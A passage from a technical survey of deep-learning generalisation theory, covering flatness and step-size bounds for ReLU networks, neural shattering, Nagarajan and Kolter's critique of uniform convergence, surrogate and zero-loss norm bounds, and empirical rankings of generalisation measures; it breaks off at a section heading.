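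In the experiments, a network with 100 hidden units learned a tent-shaped function from 30 noisy examples. With step size $\eta=0.4$, gradient descent found a simple function with few kinks, and the kinks of many units had moved outside the range of the data. With $\eta=0.01$, the function began to follow the noise. The error was smallest at an intermediate step size, so here the step size acted much like a penalty on the norm.

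### Higher dimensions and neural shattering

With $d$ input coordinates, the same inequality holds after replacing $|w_j|$ with $\|w_j\|$ and $x_{\max}$ with $R+1$. However, *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the inequality becomes a much weaker restriction.

Let the inputs be uniform on the unit ball. A unit whose boundary lies at distance $1-h$ from the centre can be active on only a cap of depth $h$, which contains a share of about $h^{(d+1)/2}$ of the examples. Squaring the share and multiplying by the mean depth gives a weight $g$ of order

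$$h^{d+2}.$$

With $d=10$ and $h=0.1$, this is $10^{-12}$ before constants, so such a unit can carry enormous weights while adding almost nothing to the curvature.

Flat networks still generalise. The proof divides the ball into a core of radius $1-\varepsilon$ and a thin shell. In the core, $g$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^{d+2}$, which gives an ordinary limit on the path norm. The shell contains a share of order $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, so even the worst possible predictions there add little to the expected loss. If the outputs are bounded, the best $\varepsilon$ gives a generalisation gap of at most order

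$$n^{-1/(2d+2)}$$

up to logarithms. No method of estimating the expected loss from the sample can be accurate to better than order $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ for the whole stable class, provided that $\eta$ is small enough for the class to contain the networks used in the proof.

For low-norm solutions, such as those favoured by weight decay, Liang and colleagues quote a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension. At that rate, halving the gap takes 16 times as many examples. For flat solutions at $d=10$, it takes about 45 times as many under the lower bound and about four million times as many under the upper bound. At $d=100$, it takes about $10^{15}$ times as many even under the lower bound. The lower bound is slower than $n^{-1/4}$ only for $d>7$, so the comparison is not very informative in low dimensions.

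The networks behind the lower bound consist of units that are rarely active:

1. Choose unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_N$ whose caps of depth $\varepsilon^2$ do not overlap. About $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ of them fit on the sphere.
2. On each cap place the unit $\varepsilon^{-2}[\langle u_i,x\rangle-(1-\varepsilon^2)]_+$. It rises from 0 to 1 across the cap and is zero everywhere else.
3. In the weighted path norm, each unit costs $\varepsilon^{-2}\cdot\varepsilon^{2(d+2)}=\varepsilon^{2d+2}$. All $N$ together cost only about $\varepsilon^{d+3}$, so the network can give each cap a positive or negative sign at will.
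4. A cap contains a share of about $\varepsilon^{d+1}$ of the inputs. If $n$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-(d+1)}$, a substantial fraction of the caps contain no training example, and the data give no information about their signs.
5. A wrong sign on a constant fraction of the caps produces a mean squared error of order $N\varepsilon^{d+1}=\varepsilon^2$, which is $n^{-2/(d+1)}$.

The ordinary path norm of such a network is of order $N\varepsilon^{-2}=\varepsilon^{-(d+1)}$, so it grows in proportion to $n$. A fixed limit on the path norm would exclude these networks once $n$ is large.

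Liang and colleagues call the corresponding behaviour in training "neural shattering". They trained a network of width 2,048 on 512 examples of a linear function in ten dimensions, with label noise of variance 1. At $\eta=0.9$ the curvature oscillated around $2/\eta\approx2.2$, as the theory assumes, but each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples and kept large weights. The mean squared distance from the true function at the training inputs was 1.105, roughly the noise variance, so the network had memorised the noise. With weight decay and $\eta=0.01$, all units stayed active and the error was 0.055. The smaller step size is unlikely to explain the improvement, because on its own it permits sharper solutions.

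### Data that are easy or hard to isolate

Dimension matters here because single examples are easier to separate from the rest in higher dimensions. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) examine how this depends on the input distribution in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*. If the inputs lie in a few $k$-dimensional balls within the larger space, the gap is at most of order $n^{-1/(2k+4)}$, up to logarithms and constants that may depend on $d$. For a single ball of full dimension, this rate is slightly slower than the $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$ above. The rate gets worse as the inputs move towards the surface of a ball.

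On the unit sphere itself, flatness gives no protection. A hyperplane can separate any point of the sphere from all the others, so we can give each example its own hidden unit, with output weight $1$ or $-1$ and an output that matches the label. The squared gradient of such a unit on its example is $y_i^2$ from the output weight, 1 from the input weights and 1 from the bias. If all labels are at most $D$ in size, the network fits every one of them with a curvature of at most

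$$1+\frac{D^2+2}n.$$

For $D=1$ and $n=10{,}000$ this is 1.0003, so the network is stable at any step size up to about 1.999. If two inputs are very close together, separating them requires very large input weights, but the length of those weights does not appear in the Hessian. In one dimension this construction fails, because a unit that is active on a point in the middle of the data is also active on everything to one side of it.

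In experiments with noise of variance 1 in 50 dimensions, a network trained on inputs from a sphere memorised the noise and ended with an error of 1.02. With inputs on 20 lines, the error was 0.07. Results on MNIST images were closer to those on the lines. On 30,000 of these images, gradient descent fitted little of the noise for tens of thousands of steps, while on Gaussian inputs with the same true function it fitted the noise quickly.

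### Flat networks that overfit under the logistic loss

The logistic loss removes the guarantee even in one dimension. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, trace this to a factor in the Hessian. In terms of the margins $q_i=y_if(x_i)$,

$$\nabla^2F_S=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{e^{-q_i}}{(1+e^{-q_i})^2}\nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{y_i}{1+e^{q_i}}\nabla^2f(x_i).$$

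Under the squared loss, every $\nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top$ has a factor of 1, whatever the prediction. Under the logistic loss, the factor is $1/4$ at margin zero and falls like $e^{-q_i}$ as the network becomes confident. The factor in the second sum falls at the same rate. Larger scores can therefore flatten the loss without making the function simpler.

Take $n$ evenly spaced points in $[-1,1]$ with any labels at all, and a network that gives every training example a margin of $\gamma$:

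1. The function is almost linear between neighbouring points. Where neighbours have opposite labels, its slope is of order $n\gamma$.
2. A change of slope of order $n\gamma$ requires one hidden unit with $|a_jw_j|$ of that order. Qiao and Wang set $a_j=\pm\sqrt{n\gamma}$, so the input weight is also at most of order $\sqrt{n\gamma}$.
3. Each derivative of $f$ with respect to a weight is then at most of order $\sqrt{n\gamma}$. With $n$ active units, the squared length of the gradient is at most of order $n^2\gamma+1$.
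4. Both sums in the Hessian contain a factor of at most $e^{-\gamma}$, so the curvature is at most of order
$$(n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

For $n=100$ and $\gamma=30$, the expression is $300{,}001\times9.4\times10^{-14}$, or about $2.8\times10^{-8}$. Including the constants from the proof raises this to about $5\times10^{-7}$, which still permits a step size of several million. If the labels are random, the network has learned only noise. The table shows the same construction as the scores grow, with $n=100$ and random labels.

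| Margin $\gamma$ | Order of the curvature | Path norm, roughly | Path norm divided by $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 0.0004 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 0.00000003 | 300,000 | 10,000 |

The curvature eventually approaches zero, while the ratio of path norm to margin does not change. A margin bound based on this ratio has a main term in the thousands in every row, so it correctly gives no guarantee for any of these networks.

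Under the squared loss, a norm limit is thus unnecessary for one-dimensional inputs, at least away from the edges of the data, because the curvature already limits the part of the path norm that matters there. Under the logistic loss, the norm limit cannot be dropped in general, because the condition on the curvature becomes easier to meet as the scores diverge and stops restricting the function.

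### What restores a guarantee

One remedy is to bring the norm back. For networks whose outputs are at most $M$ in size, with $M$ and $\|w\|$ at least 1, Qiao and Wang bound the gap by order

$$\Big(\frac{M^4\|w\|^2}{n^2}\Big)^{1/5}$$

up to logarithms, where the expected loss is over fresh labels at the same inputs. (They also extend the result to new inputs.) The bound uses no flatness, and for fixed $M$ it tends to zero whenever $\|w\|$ grows more slowly than $n$. In the overfitting construction, $\|w\|$ is of order $n\sqrt\gamma$, just large enough to escape it.

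The other remedy uses flatness where the network is uncertain. Let $n_\gamma$ be the number of training examples with $|f(x_i)|\le\gamma$, and let $h_\gamma$ be the weight function $g$ calculated from these examples alone. Then

$$1+2\int|f''(x)|\,h_\gamma(x)\,dx\le\frac n{n_\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+e^{-\gamma})^2}{e^{-\gamma}}\Big(\lambda_{\max}(\nabla^2F_S(w))+2x_{\max}F_S(w)\Big).$$

This limits the change of slope between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain examples. If half of the examples have scores within $\gamma=1$ of zero, the factor in front of the large bracket is about 10. At $\gamma=10$ it is about 22,000, even if all the examples count as uncertain. For the network with scores of $\pm30$, no example is uncertain until $\gamma$ reaches 30, and at that value the inequality allows the huge changes of slope in the construction.

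A further assumption ensures that enough examples are uncertain: the labels are random with log-odds $f_0(x)$, and the trained network's expected loss approaches that of $f_0$, however slowly. The network must then be uncertain in nearly the same places as $f_0$. Inside the region these places span, flatness improves the slow rate to an excess loss of order $n^{-2/5}$, which Qiao and Wang describe as near-optimal. The result holds at any width, but it requires bounded outputs and a training loss in the region no higher than that of $f_0$. To obtain the initial slow rate, they assume that $\|w\|$ is at most of order $n^{1-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha>0$, which is still a norm limit but a much looser one than a fixed ball.

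### Which flat networks training reaches

Qiao and Wang do not show that gradient descent reaches networks that meet these conditions, and their overfitting construction also proves only that such weights exist. In their experiments with 10 examples, fair-coin labels and $\eta=1$, gradient descent fitted all the labels, and over 100,000 steps the curvature fell towards zero instead of hovering around 2. With 80 to 400 examples and random initial weights, the network instead settled at a finite function, even at $\eta=0.01$. When they started from a network that already fitted 80 labels with scores of about 5 or 10, further training slowly pushed the scores higher.

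Qiao and Wang explain that training usually reaches the edge of stability before it reaches the flat region at infinity. The table suggests why this depends on $n$. If all the scores grow together, a network that fits random labels has a curvature of order $n^2\gamma e^{-\gamma}$, which peaks at order $n^2$ when the scores are about 1. For large $n$ this peak is far above $2/\eta$ at ordinary step sizes, so the flat solutions that overfit lie beyond a region where gradient descent is unstable. With 10 examples the peak is a hundred times lower than with 100, and gradient descent may be able to get past it.

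## Weight norms that grow with the amount of data

For the logistic loss, Qiao and Wang's norm-based bound tends to zero only if the norm of the weights grows more slowly than $n$. Every norm-adaptive bound has a similar condition, because it divides some measure of the weights by a power of $n$ and shrinks with more data only if the measure grows more slowly than that power. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter measured this growth and found that, in their main setting, published bounds rose with the size of the training set while the test error fell. They attributed this to uniform convergence itself, which fails even in their linear example with noisy coordinates.

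### Measurements on MNIST

Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer ReLU networks of width 1,024 on MNIST by stochastic gradient descent, with one example per step and a learning rate of 0.1. As in their earlier experiments on width, they stopped training once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples $n$ grew, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. The weights' distance from initialisation rose at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' spectral norms rose in proportion to $n$.

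They then evaluated two bounds: the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and a PAC-Bayes bound that, up to logarithms, is of order

$$\frac{RL\sqrt m}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\prod_{k=1}^L\|W_k\|_\sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^L\frac{\|W_k-W_k^0\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|_\sigma^2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

With $\gamma=10$, both bounds rose like $n^{0.68}$, so a sixteenfold increase in data multiplied them by about 6.6. The same increase divided the test error by about 3.3.

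The measured norms roughly account for this exponent. If all five layers contributed equally to the growth of the product, each spectral norm would grow like $n^{0.2}$, the last factor like $n^{0.4}/n^{0.2}=n^{0.2}$, and the whole bound like $n^{1+0.2-0.5}=n^{0.7}$. Rescaling the weights cannot prevent this growth, because the margin stayed at 10 while the product of norms grew, so the ratio of the margin to the product fell like $1/n$. Parameter-counting bounds are vacuous for such networks, but they fall like $1/\sqrt n$.

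Changing the centre of the ball did not remove the growth with $n$ in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments. When they trained from the same initial weights on two independent samples, the distance between the two results also grew with $n$. When they trained on a single sample in two different orders, the distance between the resulting weights grew as fast as the distance from initialisation. They had earlier recommended distance from initialisation because it does not grow with the width, but the distance from the origin grew with $n$ at much the same rate, like $n^{0.42}$ at width 256 with more than about 8,000 examples.

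The table gives the exponent of $n$ in several variants of the experiment. Setting $\gamma$ to the median margin makes the bound smaller, but half of the training examples then count as errors.

| Setting | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.43 | +0.68 |
| Main experiment, with $\gamma$ at the median margin | −0.43 | +0.48 |
| Batches of 32 examples | −0.44 | −0.23 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −0.35 | −0.07 |

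With larger batches, the bounds therefore fell as the sample size grew, though more slowly than the test error. At a fixed sample size of 16,384, switching from large to small batches raised the bounds about a hundredfold, while the test error fell slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches add noise to the updates, which moves the weights further without harming the predictions. The bounds also behaved better in shallower networks. Changing the width did not remove the problem. The exponent was 0.94 at width 128 and 0.79 at width 2,000.

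With the squared loss, the distance from initialisation grew like $n^{0.35}$ and the product of spectral norms like $n^{0.315}$. This loss has a finite minimum, so the growth is not just a side effect of a loss whose minimum lies at infinity. The growth also occurs without noisy labels, which earlier work had blamed for a similar growth of norms in kernel methods. Nagarajan's 2021 thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, restates these measurements, so it is not an independent replication.

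### A linear classifier with a simple part and a noisy part

In the linear example from Nagarajan and Kolter, the weights also grow with $n$. In the simplest form of the example, the labels $y=\pm1$ are equally likely, and each input has one signal coordinate, equal to $2y/\sqrt n$, and a vector $z$ of $d$ noise coordinates. Each noise coordinate is Gaussian with variance $32/d$, so $\|z\|^2$ is about 32.

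Training starts from zero and takes one gradient step per example, with learning rate 1, to increase $y\,h(x)$. The weights are then the sum of all $y_ix_i$. The signal weight is $2\sqrt n$, and the noise weights are $v=\sum_iy_iz_i$. The signal contributes $2\sqrt n\cdot2/\sqrt n=4$ to every margin, whereas the contribution of the noise depends on the example:

- On a new example, $z$ has nothing to do with $v$. Their inner product has mean zero and a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/d}$.
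- On a training example, $v$ contains $y_iz_i$, which adds $\|z_i\|^2\approx32$ to the margin.
- If we replace $z_i$ by $-z_i$ in a training example and keep its signal and label, the same term subtracts 32.

For $n=1{,}000$ and $d=1{,}000{,}000$, the random part has a standard deviation of about 1. The margins are about 36 on training examples, 4 on new examples and $-28$ on flipped examples. The classifier makes no training errors and has a test error of about 0.004%, yet it gets every flipped example wrong.

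The usual norm bound is useless here. The weights have norm $\sqrt{4n+32n}=6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margins are about 36. The growth of the weights exactly cancels the benefit of more data, so the main term $2BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ is about 1.9 at every $n$.

### Why a smaller class does not help

Removing the classifiers that training would never return does not rescue the bound. The proof by Nagarajan and Kolter works for any choice of typical samples:

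1. Choose any set of samples with total probability at least $1-\delta$, and call these samples typical. The hypothesis class consists of the classifiers $h_S$ that training returns on typical samples $S$.
2. Draw a sample $S$ and flip its noise to get $S'$. Gaussian noise has the same distribution after a change of sign, so $S'$ is exactly as likely as $S$. Each of the two samples fails to be typical with probability at most $\delta$.
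3. The test error of $h_S$ exceeds a small number $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. The probability that $h_S$ gets any flipped example right is less than $\delta$.
4. If $\delta\le1/4$, these four probabilities add up to less than 1, so for some $S$ none of the four failures occurs. Its classifier belongs to the class, $S'$ is typical, and
$$|F(h_S)-F_{S'}(h_S)|\ge1-\varepsilon .$$

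The theorem holds once $d$ is at least of order $n\ln(n/\delta)$ and $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For any single classifier, the flipped sample is extremely unlikely to occur. But a uniform bound must exclude the same set of samples for every classifier, and it cannot exclude all the flipped samples because together they are as probable as the original ones. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the argument to bounds whose value depends on the individual classifier, so norm-adaptive bounds have the same problem.

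They found the same effect in a trained network. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.1, and the task was to predict which sphere an input came from. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, and its test error fell roughly like $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Moving every training point to the other sphere and changing its label produced a sample with the same distribution, and the network misclassified every point in it. The effect depends on how close the spheres are. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both samples perfectly, so this argument no longer showed any failure.

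Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks learn a simple decision boundary with many tiny fluctuations around the training points. The fluctuations rarely affect new inputs, but they are complex enough to make a uniform bound too loose to be useful. The sphere experiment supports this conjecture for one artificial task.

### Two-sided bounds and what remains open

The result rules out useful two-sided bounds, which limit $|F(h)-F_S(h)|$, in these problems. It also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds that have been converted to cover non-randomised predictors in either of the two standard ways. With one of these conversions, the bound in the linear example is at least about 0.22, however small the true gap is. The argument does not apply to bounds for modified networks, such as Dziugaite and Roy's randomised ones. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compressing or randomising a network may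 suppress the noisy part of its weights.

A guarantee of good performance needs only a one-sided (upper) bound on $F(h)-F_S(h)$. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that the flipped sample makes a good classifier look bad. A guarantee of low test error has to rule out the opposite case, a bad classifier that looks good on the training set. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the same point.

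No example of this kind could rule out one-sided bounds. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) observe in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that if a method generalises well, one can define the typical samples as those on which it returns a predictor with low expected loss. Every predictor the method returns on these samples then has a small one-sided gap on every sample. This argument is circular as a proof of generalisation because it assumes the low expected loss. Nagarajan and Kolter's objection still matters in practice because existing proof techniques essentially bound both sides.

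They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. In their linear example, weight decay alone would not change the predicted labels. Minimising $-\frac1n\sum_iy_i\langle w,x_i\rangle+\lambda\|w\|^2$ gives weights in the same direction as before, so the classifier would still misclassify the flipped sample. With other losses or data, a penalty can change the direction of the weights as well as their length.

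### Bounding a surrogate instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a different predictor, the surrogate, and then compare it with the trained one. For a trained predictor $\hat h$ and a surrogate $\tilde h$,

$$F(\hat h)-F_S(\hat h)=\big[F(\hat h)-F(\tilde h)\big]+\big[F(\tilde h)-F_S(\tilde h)\big]+\big[F_S(\tilde h)-F_S(\hat h)\big].$$

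Uniform convergence has to control only the middle bracket, over the class of possible surrogates. The other two brackets need separate arguments.

In the linear example above, a natural surrogate is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. Only one weight remains, so the surrogate belongs to a tiny class. Both classifiers fit the training set, and the margin calculation shows that their test errors are almost equal. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this simpler classifier, but objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original generalises. The surrogate method still has this limitation, because it uses uniform convergence for part of the explanation and a direct calculation for the rest.

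Negrea and colleagues construct surrogates by discarding information about the training data. In their example, the inputs are strings of $d$ random bits, and the label indicates whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on the opposites of the $n$ training inputs, formed by flipping every bit. It has no training error and errs on at most $n$ of the $2^d$ possible inputs, but it is almost always wrong on the sample of opposites. A two-sided bound over the learned classifiers is therefore close to 1.

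The surrogate forgets the first $k$ bits of every training input. To classify a new input, it fills in the missing bits at random, recomputes the training labels and applies the learned classifier. Its expected test error is the same as before, but its error on the opposite sample is only about $2^{-k}$. The expected generalisation gap of the original classifier is then at most

$$(n-1)2^{-d}+2\sqrt{\ln2}\,\sqrt{n\big((d-k)n+1\big)}\;2^{-k}.$$

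With $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, forgetting 20 bits gives a bound of 0.14, and forgetting 30 gives 0.00013. Such a surrogate can also make the argument circular. If it forgets everything, it no longer depends on the data, but its training loss then equals, on average, the expected loss we wanted to bound. In this example a direct count of the errors already gives a good bound, so the surrogate mainly demonstrates the method.

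Their other application is linear regression with more dimensions than examples. The labels are $y=\langle w^*,x\rangle$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so no predictor can have an expected squared loss below $\sigma^2$. Let $\hat w$ be the shortest weight vector that fits every training label exactly, including the noise. Earlier work had shown that its expected loss can still approach $\sigma^2$, which is called benign overfitting. Negrea and colleagues prove that a two-sided bound over any class that contains $\hat w$ with probability above $2/3$ stays above $1.5\,\sigma^2$, although the true gap between the training and expected losses of $\hat w$ tends to $\sigma^2$.

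Their surrogate is the projection of $w^*$ onto the span of the training inputs, which is the shortest vector that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Over the class of these projections, the two-sided gap tends to zero. They bound the remaining error, which comes from fitting the noise, with the earlier direct analysis. After correcting a mistake, they assume the same conditions on the input covariance as that analysis, so the surrogate offers a new explanation but does not extend the guarantee to new cases.

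### Adding zero training loss to the norm limit

Zhou and colleagues show that a norm limit can explain benign overfitting if the class contains only predictors with zero training loss. They study a regression problem with a few signal coordinates of variance 1 and a very large number of junk coordinates, whose variances add up to $\lambda$. The labels depend only on the signal coordinates and on noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

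As the number of junk coordinates goes to infinity, the junk parts of different examples become orthogonal. The least-norm predictor $\hat w$ can then fit the noise in each label using the junk part of that example, with almost no effect on predictions for new examples. On the signal coordinates, $\hat w$ matches least squares with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared norm. If $\lambda$ grows with $n$ but more slowly than $n$, the expected loss of $\hat w$ tends to $\sigma^2$, while $\|\hat w\|^2$ grows like $\sigma^2n/\lambda$.

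Since the training loss is zero, a bound on the gap can prove this only if the bound tends to exactly $\sigma^2$. The table shows the largest gap over different classes as $n$ goes to infinity.

| Class | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| All $w$ with $\Vert w\Vert\le\Vert\hat w\Vert$ | infinite |
| The predictors $\hat w$ from typical samples | at least $3\sigma^2$ |
| Least-norm fits to noise-free labels (Negrea and colleagues) | 0 |
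| All $w$ with zero training loss and $\Vert w\Vert\le\alpha\Vert\hat w\Vert$ | $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ |

The gap over the whole ball diverges because the sample covariance only approximates the input covariance. The error shrinks like $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$, but a long weight vector in the worst direction multiplies it by the squared norm, which grows like $n/\lambda$, so the product grows like $\sqrt{n/\lambda}$. Zhou and colleagues prove this for two-sided bounds and expect one-sided bounds over the ball to diverge too.

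The figure of $3\sigma^2$ comes from flipping the junk coordinates. The predictor trained on the flipped sample reproduces the noise in the original labels with the wrong sign, so it misses each label by about twice the noise. Its loss on the original sample is about $4\sigma^2$, while its expected loss is $\sigma^2$. The same lower bound holds for many other methods that fit the labels exactly, including the one that minimises the $\ell_1$ norm.

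Requiring zero training loss removes the flipped predictors from the class, since their loss on the sample is $4\sigma^2$. The remaining predictors differ from $\hat w$ only in directions orthogonal to all the training inputs, where the largest variance of the inputs is about $\lambda/n$. In a ball of radius $\alpha\|\hat w\|$, the squared length of this difference is at most about $(\alpha^2-1)\sigma^2n/\lambda$, so the expected loss rises by at most about $(\alpha^2-1)\sigma^2$. A predictor in this class whose norm is 10% above the minimum therefore has an expected loss of at most $1.21\,\sigma^2$ in the limit.

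This class depends on the training sample, unlike a ball fixed in advance. Learning theory has long used such classes for problems without noise. The sharper bound that Schliserman and Koren used for smooth losses also improves when the training loss is small, but an earlier bound of this type contained a factor of $200{,}000\ln^3n$. That is far too large to show convergence to $\sigma^2$, which here requires a constant of exactly 1.

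### From one regression problem to general Gaussian data

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend this result to Gaussian inputs with any covariance $\Sigma$ and to any compact set of weight vectors. They measure the size of the set by its Gaussian width, which resembles Rademacher complexity with Gaussian variables in place of random signs. For the Euclidean ball of radius $B\ge\|w^*\|$, with high probability every $w$ in the ball with zero training loss satisfies

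$$F(w)\le(1+o(1))\,\frac{B^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}n .$$

This is essentially the square of $BR/\sqrt n$, with $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ in place of $R^2$.

To apply it, one needs to know how large $B$ must be for the ball to contain a predictor that fits the data. If the variance is spread over far more than $n$ directions, Koehler and colleagues show that $\|\hat w\|$ is at most about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$. Inserting this value gives

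$$F(\hat w)\lesssim\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n}\Big)^2 .$$

For $n=10{,}000$, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)=100$ and $\sigma=\|w^*\|=1$, the norm is at most about 11 and the bound is 1.21. At $n=1{,}000{,}000$ the norm is about 101, but the bound falls to 1.02. The weights grow like $\sqrt n$ because they have to fit more noise, and the bound correctly tends to $\sigma^2$. Growth with $n$ is therefore compatible with a useful norm bound, provided that the growth is no faster than fitting the noise requires and the constant in the bound is sharp. (If a few directions have large variance, a refined version treats them separately.)

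Replacing the Euclidean ball with an $\ell_1$ ball gave the first proof that the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm can approach the lowest possible loss with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. The result requires $\ln d$ to grow faster than $n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For $n=100$, $d$ would have to be well above $e^{100}\approx2.7\times10^{43}$.

These theorems assume linear predictors, Gaussian inputs and an exact fit. Koehler and colleagues expect similar bounds for other input distributions, but describe extending them to deep networks as a challenge. They do not explain the MNIST measurements, where the bounds grew even without added label noise.

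### Bounds that use only the trained predictor

Bartlett and Long consider bounds on the excess loss $F(\hat w)-\sigma^2$ of the least-norm predictor $\hat w$ that depend only on $\hat w$, the sample size $n$ and the failure probability $\delta$. Such a bound may use any property of $\hat w$, including any norm. It must hold for every distribution with light enough tails and must not get much worse when $n$ increases by up to a factor of two.

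For any such bound, whatever norm it uses, they construct distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the true excess loss is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ with high probability. Yet for most sample sizes, the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant at least half of the time.

The proof compares two situations that produce the same distribution of predictors. In one, all inputs come from a fixed list of $2n$ vectors, and the sample is just large enough to contain about half of them. About 35% of the list appears exactly once. The predictor has memorised one noisy label for each of those inputs, so its expected squared error on a fresh label there is $2\sigma^2$. The excess loss is therefore at least about $0.35\,\sigma^2$. In the other situation, every input is a new Gaussian vector. The training inputs never occur again, and memorising their noise does almost no harm.

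In the first situation, inputs that appear several times have conflicting labels, and the least-norm method fits the average of those labels. Bartlett and Long choose the label noise in the second situation to match these averages, so the predictors have the same distribution in both. A bound that depends only on the predictor and the sample size must then be large in both situations, although the excess loss is large in only one.

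This does not contradict the bound for predictors with zero training loss. Koehler and colleagues point out that the result only excludes bounds that cannot use the training loss or the noise level. The training loss would distinguish the two situations, because no predictor can exactly fit conflicting labels for the same input.

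## Tests of which quantities track the generalisation of trained networks

Nagarajan and Kolter measured how norms grow with the amount of data, mostly in one kind of network. Larger experiments vary many training settings at once to test whether networks with a smaller norm, or a smaller value of some other quantity, also have a smaller generalisation gap.

### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on two image datasets and evaluated over 40 measures. Their main results cover 2,187 combinations of settings on CIFAR10, with three options each for batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. Without a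 common stopping point, the norm of a diverging network would partly depend on how long it was trained.

The first score, Kendall's rank correlation, compares networks in pairs. It is 1 if the network with the larger measure always has the larger gap, $-1$ if it always has the smaller gap, and 0 if the measure and the gap are unrelated. The second score compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over all seven settings. This keeps a measure from scoring well just because it tracks one influential setting. A measure that ranked depths perfectly and was otherwise random would get 0.36 on the first score but only 0.11 on the second.

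| Measure | All pairs | One setting varied, average | Only depth varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | +0.53 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.33 |
| Path norm | +0.37 | +0.31 | +0.93 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | +0.48 | +0.52 | +0.82 |
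| The true gap plus noise of 0.02 | +0.71 | +0.49 | +0.72 |

Spectral complexity ranked about 77% of all pairs in the wrong order, in large part because deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps but larger spectral complexity. The correlation was also negative for each of the other six settings. Stronger dropout, for example, usually reduced the gap but tended to increase the norms. Distance from initialisation also had a negative score, even among networks trained without weight decay, so weight decay pulling the weights towards the origin cannot fully explain that score.

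The path norm, by contrast, had a positive correlation for every setting and ranked about 69% of pairs correctly. The results are therefore evidence against particular norms, not all norms. The best measure in the table was sharpness. Sharpness here means the inverse of the largest worst-case perturbation that keeps the training error below 0.1, with each weight's perturbation scaled to the weight's size. In 2017, *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* had suggested, from smaller experiments, that some combination of sharpness and norms captures much of generalisation.

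A measure can correlate with the generalisation gap because one setting changes both. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested how much a measure reduces uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of the settings are already known. In the least favourable case, sharpness removed about 5% of the uncertainty, spectral complexity 4% and the path norm 2%, compared with 16% for the true gap with noise of 0.02. Spectral complexity does well here because the test ignores whether the relationship is positive or negative.

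### Failures that averages hide

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) judged each measure by its worst result rather than its average, because an average can hide a theory's failures. For example, a theory could score well on average if it predicted the effect of depth correctly in most networks but always wrongly in some.

The experiments used CIFAR10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each test compared two groups of ten networks that differed only in learning rate, width, depth, dataset or number of training examples. A measure's error was the share of pairs, weighted by the difference in their generalisation gaps, for which it predicted the wrong direction of change. Across about 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time in at least one setting.

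The failures depended on what changed:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms instead grew with the data, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.
- Depth was hard for every measure. One PAC-Bayes measure of flatness worked when the depth rose from 3 to 4, but failed completely from 4 to 5.
- Width had so little effect on the gap that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons stood out from random variation. All measures had a worst-case error close to 1 on these.
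- Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

This criterion is demanding because a single failure rules a measure out, and some measures were reliable over much of the range. A failure also does not make a bound invalid, because an upper bound can hold for two networks and still rank them in the wrong order.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why a norm can predict generalisation without causing it. If training returns the shortest weight vector with margin at least 1 on every example, the vector's norm reflects how well the data separate, and a bound based on the norm can be accurate. But since rescaling the weights does not change the error rate, the norm is informative only together with the training method that produced it.

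### Why no formula can be close for every network

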